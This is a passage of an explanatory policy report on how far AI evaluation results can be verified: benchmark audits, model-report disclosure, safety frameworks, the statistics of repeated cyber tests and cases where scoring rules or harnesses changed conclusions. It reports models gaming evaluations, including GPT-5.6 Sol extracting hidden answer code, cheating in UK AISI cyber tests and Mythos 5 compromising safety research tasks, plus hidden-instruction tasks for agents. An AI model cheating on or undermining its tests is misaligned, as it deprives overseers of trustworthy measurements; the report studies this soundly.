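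Some of these disagreements may be errors in the audit. Ghosh and colleagues used software to match different names for the same thing across sources. They checked samples of 200 names of each kind by hand and found that the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Treating two benchmarks as one creates a false disagreement, while splitting one benchmark into two hides that two parties tested the same thing, which would make the 98.2% too high. The audit's most striking example is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

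### Developers compared with outside testers

The audit had results from both the developer and an outside tester for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. None of the developers' entries included the temperature or the maximum output length. The outside testers' entries included 16.6% of these fields on average.

Both sides tested the same models on the same benchmarks, so the gap can't come from developers choosing tests that are harder to document. The gap means the developers' entries in this collection are of no use for recreating the settings, but the developers may still have recorded those settings internally, and their tests may have been no worse.

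The gap doesn't prove that developers failed to publish their settings. A contributor copying a score from a paper can miss a setting reported in the appendix, whereas testing software exports settings automatically, so part of the gap may come from how the scores were collected. The 180 pairs are only 0.4% of the total, and the outside testers also left out five of every six settings.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that their collection is not a census and that it contains too many English-language benchmarks and frontier-scale models. A more important limit for a government is that the collection consists mostly of public tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Only 0.8% of the pairs on safety benchmarks had results from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance, because anyone with access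 to a model can run a public safety benchmark. A developer's confidential test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is not in the collection unless the developer publishes the result.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade tests of this more sensitive kind, the chemical and biological benchmarks in the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show what developers disclosed without the checklist.

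Two of the three researchers graded most of the tests independently, and all three then settled the disagreements. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard, but they published their reasons for each grade.

STREAM's 28 criteria come to 23 if alternatives count only once. At least one report met 16 of the 23 in part or in full, and eight of these in full. No report met the other seven. Individual tests did much worse than this combined best:

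- The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk.
- The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

Developers even reported the same test differently. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no scores for human experts, and the other two companies did the reverse.

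The missing human scores made a considerable difference to what a reader could learn. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw that it was somewhat better than they were. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test the comparison flatters the model, because the experts took a harder version.)

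The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned departing from it. But a reader of the report would have concluded, probably wrongly, that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

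Of the seven criteria that no report met, Reed and colleagues single out three:

- A sample question. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons, and without an example, readers could not tell whether they called for recall of facts or for planning.
- A full account of elicitation. The reports gave some basic information, but too little to judge whether more effort would have raised the scores.
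- Results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not say how the results would combine into a higher level of risk.

Secrecy may explain the first two, although STREAM allows for it. It is a weaker excuse for the third. Reed and colleagues think developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, but could still publish an indicative set of results that would worry them, without binding themselves to it.

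The sample is small and now old. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, partly because others had published too little to compare, so reporting across the industry was probably worse on average. They also left out uplift trials and attacks on safeguards, which STREAM does not cover.

Reports also commonly omitted information about the testers' independence, for which STREAM has no criterion. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. A reader of such a report might know that an outsider had tested the model, but not how long they had access or whether they could examine the model's weights or only use a chatbot.

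### Assessments of newer reports

Later surveys use other criteria, so they do not show whether the seven missing items have since appeared. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models at a total cost of less than $3. Safety evaluations and critical risks made up 45% of the score. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached 80%, while most providers stayed below 60%. Providers lost the most points for missing information about deception, followed by hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

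Mamirov and colleagues also collected 947 different section names from the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels. This is a practical reason for a standard form, since anyone looking for a fact has to guess what the developer called it.

In 2026, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. (CAISS is Simula's own centre for AI security and is unrelated to the American CAISSI.) Some results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, on large computing budgets or on configurations that customers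 cannot use. A more complete record would help with the reliance on internal software, but not with the large computing budgets or unavailable configurations.

Simula found similar practices at the other two companies and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about test material in training data. It also found that Anthropic had stopped publishing some of these details. The trend was therefore mixed, although Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed.

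Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic placed a UK AI Security Institute finding under a reassuring headline. The institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. A completeness check would give full credit for this result because Anthropic did include it. Simula also reports that Anthropic, without explicitly telling users, added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks. An outsider who re-ran such a task and got a lower score might wrongly suspect Anthropic of exaggerating.

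Evaluation reports on a model can also leave out the products built on it. The AI Agent Index, an annual survey of AI agents, identified 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The survey found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 fields, most of which concerned safety and how agents interact with other systems.

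### What companies promise about outside checks

A company's safety policy describes how it will test future models and who will see the results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

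These low scores partly reflect a demanding yardstick, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. A better guide to what is feasible may be their calculation that a company that adopted the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%. The criteria on outside checks and on sharing results bear most directly on verification:

| What the company promises | Highest scores | Other companies |
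|---|---|---|
| Outsiders help to design or review its capability tests | None above 25% | 25% or less |
| Outsiders repeat its capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | 25% or less |
| Outsiders repeat its tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | 0% to 10% |
| It shares evaluation results | Anthropic 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% | Google DeepMind 43%; lowest score 0% |
| It lets outside evaluators report without interference | None above 0% | 0% |

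Companies were far more willing to promise to report their own results than to let outsiders repeat the tests. Anthropic promised to publish summaries and to give further information to government bodies and its board. OpenAI promised to publish the results behind decisions on major releases. Both companies reserved the right to decide whether to involve outsiders in repeating capability tests.

The row of zeros is the most worrying because, without a promise of non-interference, a company can give an evaluator full access and still ask it to soften or withhold an unwelcome finding. Readers who see only favourable outside reports cannot tell whether there were also unfavourable ones.

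Companies scored higher on external audits, but the audits they promised were narrow checks of compliance. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, received 90% for promising an annual external audit of compliance with its policy. Anthropic received 75% for a roughly annual outside review, limited to whether staff had followed the procedures. A reviewer could confirm that a committee had met before a release without assessing the quality of the test it discussed. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's policy, which bears on their independence as evaluators.

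The grades also become outdated quickly. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In August 2025, xAI removed its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and wrote instead that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications, so Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores.

### Promises and practice

A company's policy and its model reports can't replace each other, because the policy records what the company says it will do and the reports are evidence of what it did. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model report, although it had promised in its policy, then still a draft, to share evaluation results. Researchers surveying policies would have given xAI credit for the promise, while those surveying model reports would have had nothing to grade.

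Companies can also do more in practice than they have promised. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's policy a score of only 16%, yet the company was among those that reached 80% for documentation in the survey by Mamirov and colleagues. Anthropic had not promised non-interference, but it published the British institute's unfavourable finding about Mythos 5. This counts in Anthropic's favour, though it does not rule out other criticisms that went unpublished.

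A promise is still useful because outsiders can hold the company to it. This matters more now that California can fine companies up to $1 million for breaching their own policies, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach is legally unclear.

Companies that publish nothing skew the results of both kinds of survey. Six companies that promised a safety policy at the 2024 Seoul summit had not published one, so Stelling and colleagues could not grade them. The median score of 18% therefore covers only companies that published the policy they had promised.

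### Complete but false records

Surveys of documents have the same weakness as any completeness check, because they give credit for false entries as well as true ones. Suppose Heron 2 had really solved 16 of the 40 cyber tasks, one more than the threshold, and Northfield had written 6 in its record. Under STREAM or Evaluation Cards, the false record would score the same as an accurate one, and higher than the record of an honest company that left a field blank because nobody had kept the information.

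Careful readers can catch some falsehoods from the documents alone. If Northfield changed the score but forgot to change the margin of error, the two would be inconsistent. Simula used this sort of reading to criticise the headline on Mythos 5, since the same report contained evidence against that headline. But if a company alters its figures consistently, readers won't be able to tell from the documents.

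Scoring by software lets researchers survey thousands of results with little effort, but it makes the problem somewhat worse because developers can see which fields to fill in, truthfully or not. To expose Northfield's false score, someone would have to re-score the logged outputs or, if the company had forged the log as well, re-run the evaluation.

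## What repeated and joint testing can confirm

A second tester can catch a false figure only if they know how much two honestly reported results can differ, and that difference depends on the kind of check.

Re-scoring leaves the least room for differences. A checker who applies Northfield's stated rule to its log should get exactly 6 of 40, and any other number needs an explanation. Open-ended behaviour is harder to grade. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI grades of the same attempts and found that they disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the AI grader and the language. A checker who uses a different grader can therefore get a different total even if no one cheated.

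Re-running can confirm that the developer's score is typical for that model on those tasks. A fresh test can confirm something broader, that the conclusion does not depend on one particular set of tasks, but two honest results can then be much further apart. A score from T tasks with k attempts at each has two sources of error:

(standard error)² = B/T + W/(T × k)

B is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others. W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only the term containing W.

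Suppose a model succeeds half the time on a test of 79 tasks, with B at 0.1225 and W at 0.1275. The standard error is 5.6 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.3 with five and 4.1 with ten, and no number of attempts will bring it below 3.9. A re-run uses the same tasks, so the B term cancels when the two scores are compared. With ten attempts per task, two testers should get scores within about 3.5 points of each other 95% of the time. If the second tester writes 79 new tasks of the same kind, that margin grows to about 11.5 points. An eight-point gap would therefore be a warning sign only if both testers used the same tasks.

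### Why exact repeats fail

Testers can remove most of the randomness in a model's output by lowering the temperature to zero. But NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the international network's guidance for outside evaluators, warns that some variation remains, for instance because of how providers batch requests.

The same model may also differ between providers. They can set different limits on the length of text it can handle, or one may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. NAAIMES therefore recommends recording the provider, the model version and the exact version of the test code.

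In some tests, a model's score depends heavily on its token budget. According to OpenAI, models did up to 59% better in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Giving a model different tools can also change its score.

Tests by human experts are the hardest to repeat. In 2024, UK AISI wrote that its experts usually tried each scenario only once. An expert who repeats a scenario has learned from the first attempt, and a different expert brings different ideas.

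### Three runs in ten and six runs in ten

UK AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 in May, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

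It looks as though the model became twice as good in a month. But ten runs are very few. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion. For a success rate p in n runs, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both results are compatible with the same true success rate, such as 45%.

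Overlapping intervals do not settle whether the two versions differ, so a direct comparison is better. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide the nine successes in the 20 runs at least this unevenly between two equally good versions. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeed, and in 62,120 of them, or 37%, the split is at least as uneven as three and six. This result (p ≈ 0.37) is far above the customary 5% limit. The newer version would have had to finish nine runs, rather than six, to get below it.

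How many runs would have been enough? Suppose the true rates are 30% and 60%, and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

n = [1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)²

where 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The answer is about 42. Fisher's test is more cautious and would need closer to 50. With ten runs of each version, it would detect a true doubling from 30% to 60% only about one time in eight.

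Eighty-four runs at up to 100 million tokens each could use 8.4 billion tokens, so testers have good reason for stopping at ten. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise. This uses a budget better, but the record should then also state the stopping rule.

UK AISI is probably right that the newer version was stronger, but the difference between 3 and 6 finished runs on the first attack is only weak evidence for this. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs of a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. If the older version also had ten attempts at it, that difference could again be chance (p ≈ 0.21), but two differences in the same direction are stronger evidence than one.

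The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs, because a model that fails at step 31 has done much better than one that fails at step 3. The April version averaged 22 steps. UK AISI also plots the lowest and highest runs, which helps, but readers cannot calculate a standard error from this range because it tends to widen as testers add runs. A list of the ten individual results would fit on one line and let readers make any comparison they wanted.

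The number of runs can change within one chart. For three older models, UK AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. A record should therefore give the number of runs at each budget.

The record must also name the model version. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* mentions sceptics who argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs, while the April version of Mythos Preview finished 3 and the May version finished 6. Someone who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could therefore support either side. UK AISI stated that it had tested a newer version, and remarked that such updates can noticeably change its estimates without a new release.

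### Joint tests by the British and American institutes

After their joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release.

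The institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public set of 41 weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. They switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

| Model on The Last Ones | Finished runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
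| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Best earlier result that UK AISI and CAISI cite | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the leading models, but the number of finished runs alone only partly supports this. Kimi K3 finished one of its ten runs. The difference from a model that finished seven of ten is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). The difference from a model that finished six falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06), and a comparison with one that finished three provides no evidence of a difference.

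ExploitBench separates the models much more clearly. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of 41 cases on average. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

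UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests they could run. Their overall estimate of its cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so they gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

The assessment credits all runs to both institutes together, so readers can't tell whether the institutes divided the work or one repeated the other's. Only the latter would count as a repeated test. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. A company can't quietly update published weights, so anyone with enough computing power could then repeat the ExploitBench part.

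### The international network's test of agents

The international network has published three joint tests. The third, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested AI agents in 2025. The testers wanted to find out how to test agents, so the models' scores were secondary. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States did not, although the testers used an American version of one benchmark.

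Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful. In others, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The better model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. Two other models graded the attempts, and people then graded them again without seeing the AI grades.

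The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But people also disagreed with each other, because some tasks were ambiguous. It was unclear, for instance, whether an agent leaks data if it sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Unless the testers settle such questions beforehand, a second group can re-score the same log in good faith and get a different result.

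This strand was a joint test with little repetition. Singapore ran the main test, and the results come from a single run for each model and language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the members' roles in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya moved from grading outputs to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. So the number of governments named on a report does not show how many obtained the result independently.

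The cyber strand, led by UK AISI, came closer to a repeated experiment. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, which has 79 easier ones. They agreed on a common setup with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time:

- Attempts: On InterCode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks (57%) on some attempts and failed them on others. For the other model it was 39 tasks (49%). The uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
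- Temperature: Higher values made one model worse and hardly affected the other.
- Budget: One model used up its tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, yet twice the budget barely helped.
- Tools and instructions: Removing one of two programming tools had no significant effect, and neither did changes to the instructions.

The first result shows that a single attempt at a task reveals little. A checker who ran each InterCode task once could get a different result from the original on dozens of tasks, even with an identical setup. The average across tasks would be much more stable, because lucky and unlucky attempts partly cancel out.

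Five attempts per task seemed to be enough here, whereas the Mythos comparison needed about 42 runs. The formula at the start of this section explains most of the difference. Five attempts at each of 79 tasks produce 395 results, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The Last Ones is one long task, so ten runs produce ten results.

The findings on token budgets should not be applied to newer models. The agents in this exercise improved little beyond a million tokens, while Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Tests with a budget fixed according to the 2025 results would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview's capabilities.

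### The network's published practices

In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

1. decide what they want to learn before they test;
2. describe their methods so that others can repeat the test;
3. match the elicitation to the purpose;
4. check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
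5. report each evaluation separately;
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
7. estimate the uncertainty and make the setup realistic;
8. consider other languages and cultures.

These are principles, so a tester could follow all eight and still not report the number of runs. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls them a "preliminary consensus". The members and the industry representatives they consulted did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, which is the most important open question for a standard record.

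The July guidance from NAAIMES is more specific. It recommends several attempts per task, margins of error and complete logs, including those of any AI grader. Labels in the logs should distinguish trial runs from the final test, so a checker can see whether the developer picked its best run.

But the guidance covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards, behaviour and human uplift, which cover most of what a government would want to know about a dangerous model. Much of the advice also applies to agents, and the network plans to work on them next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

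### Testing on withheld data

Re-running a test can't show whether a model learned the answers during training, because that would raise its score both times. NIST's July 2026 testbed, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), avoids this problem by keeping the test data from developers.

NIST runs voluntary tests of AI models as a neutral host (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how well leading models perform on them. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and measures. NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

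The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks and fields. According to NIST, all three tests concern image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* lists the test material as quantum dots (tiny structures used in quantum research), genomic data and events in videos. None of the tests measures a dangerous capability, so a high score does not show whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

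The method could be extended to such tests. NIST intends AITE to eventually handle sensitive but unclassified data. A host would also have to run the model on computers the developer can't monitor, since the developer could otherwise read the questions as they arrive.

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in withheld questions. If an answer key is wrong, every model's score is wrong for the same reason. The host therefore needs someone independent to check the questions.

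### OpenAI's recommendations for testing agents

OpenAI published its recommendations for outside evaluators in May 2026. They come from a company whose models these evaluators test. The most useful one is to state what kind of claim a test is meant to support, because each kind needs a different setup:

| Claim | Setup that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| The model is capable of a task | The strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have |
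| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question, within a stated budget |

Two careful testers can publish different scores for the same model without either result refuting the other. A tester who wants a fair comparison holds the setup constant, while one who wants to know the model's full ability adapts the setup to the model.

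OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, they should call it a lower bound. Where they can measure success over repeated attempts, they should consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

The difference between the Mythos figures matters less when an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average for one success, and at 60%, 1.7. Ten attempts at 30% give a 97% chance of at least one success, and even at Kimi K3's 10%, the chance is 65%. If an attacker can make ten attempts and nobody notices the failures, it hardly matters whether the true rate is 30% or 60%. It would matter more against a defended network, because the first failure might raise the alarm.

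Some of the advice goes against OpenAI's interests, because stronger elicitation makes it harder for any developer to claim that its model is harmless. Other parts suit the company. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own agent software, and gives Codex as an example of a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. A rival's model may do worse in software that OpenAI designed around its own models. The details OpenAI wants evaluators to publish are also subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". A government could adopt the three kinds of claim and leave the choice of shared harness to someone who does not sell a model.

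The recommendations do not address how outsiders should test whether a model misbehaves of its own accord, which OpenAI says needs more work.

### When two testers share a blind spot

Suppose two testers each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they use the same tasks and those tasks cause the misses, both will miss it 20% of the time, so the second test increases confidence without making a miss less likely.

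Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come first. UK AISI pointed out that this failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A second institute running the same simulation would probably have seen the model get stuck in the same place, and a hundred more runs might have produced a very precise score of zero without ever testing the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

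The Last Ones can mislead in the other direction because it has no active defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI can agree perfectly on a score without learning how the model would perform against a company that defends itself.

A second tester can miss a model's cheating as easily as the first. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If both testers count captured flags without reading the logs, their scores may match because the model took the same shortcut each time.

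Testers can also inherit a developer's mistakes. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, which saves time, but if the company has overlooked a method, evaluators who follow its advice may overlook it too. NAAIMES suggests that evaluators first check on a few tasks whether their results roughly match the developer's published scores, and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find a broken setup, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores match will reproduce the developer's errors along with its result. It would be safer to record the first result before looking at the developer's, and to publish both along with every change made in between.

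## Cases in which the details of a record changed the conclusion

Several prominent results about AI models looked quite different in 2026 once someone examined how the testers had obtained them. In the cases below, the deciding detail was the scoring rule, the harness, the tasks or the run log. These cases show that a missing field can reverse a conclusion, but not how often this happens. Most published results lack the settings needed to look for more examples. The known cases are also limited to those where someone chose to disclose the detail, and a developer has more reason to do so when the detail makes its model look better.

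### The scoring rule: 11 hours or 270

METR measures a model by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

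| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

A simplified example shows how the rule for counting cheating affects the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the same ten attempts can imply a time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks.

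Each rule has a drawback. METR's usual rule gives no credit for tasks that the model could have solved honestly but didn't, so the result may be too low. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets a passing grade by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

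According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not know that it had contributed little to this conclusion.

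A record of this test needs to include the scoring rule and the number of attempts it affected. It also needs to include the exact instructions, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

### The harness: 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, scores models partly on how few actions they need compared with people.

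GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

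ARC Prize then ran OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and works in the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are the two that OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the games that are not public:

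| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differed in reasoning effort as well as harness. When effort is the same, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at the maximum setting and 45.1 points at the high setting. Effort made little difference in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning than it did at any effort setting in the Standard harness.

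OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% and declared the benchmark saturated. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had published the same comparison without that caveat. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. This is still about eight times its predecessor's score, but it does not support the claim that Astra had almost perfected the games under the older conditions.

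The comparison with people also depends on the harness. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize measured this in the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard score suits a comparison between companies, while the higher score shows what Astra can do for OpenAI's customers, who have the same memory features. If a rule required extra safeguards at a score of 80%, whether Astra needed them would depend on the harness. OpenAI has an interest in the harness that favours its model, but ARC Prize ran both and now labels each result, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

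### The tasks: SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Faulty tasks survive any re-run, so they are harder to notice than a missing setting.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and writes a change to the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change is correct. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate problem. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which suggested that the best models still could not solve about a fifth of the problems.

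*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) showed that faulty tests caused many of the failures. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In most of these, the tests required details missing from the description. One problem required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so its tests rejected working solutions. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

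If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score on the whole set would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that. The scores may also have been too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on the project's release notes, which it had evidently seen in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

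Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the entire gain over six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't prove that the gain came from memory, but it means the score alone cannot show whether models had become better programmers.

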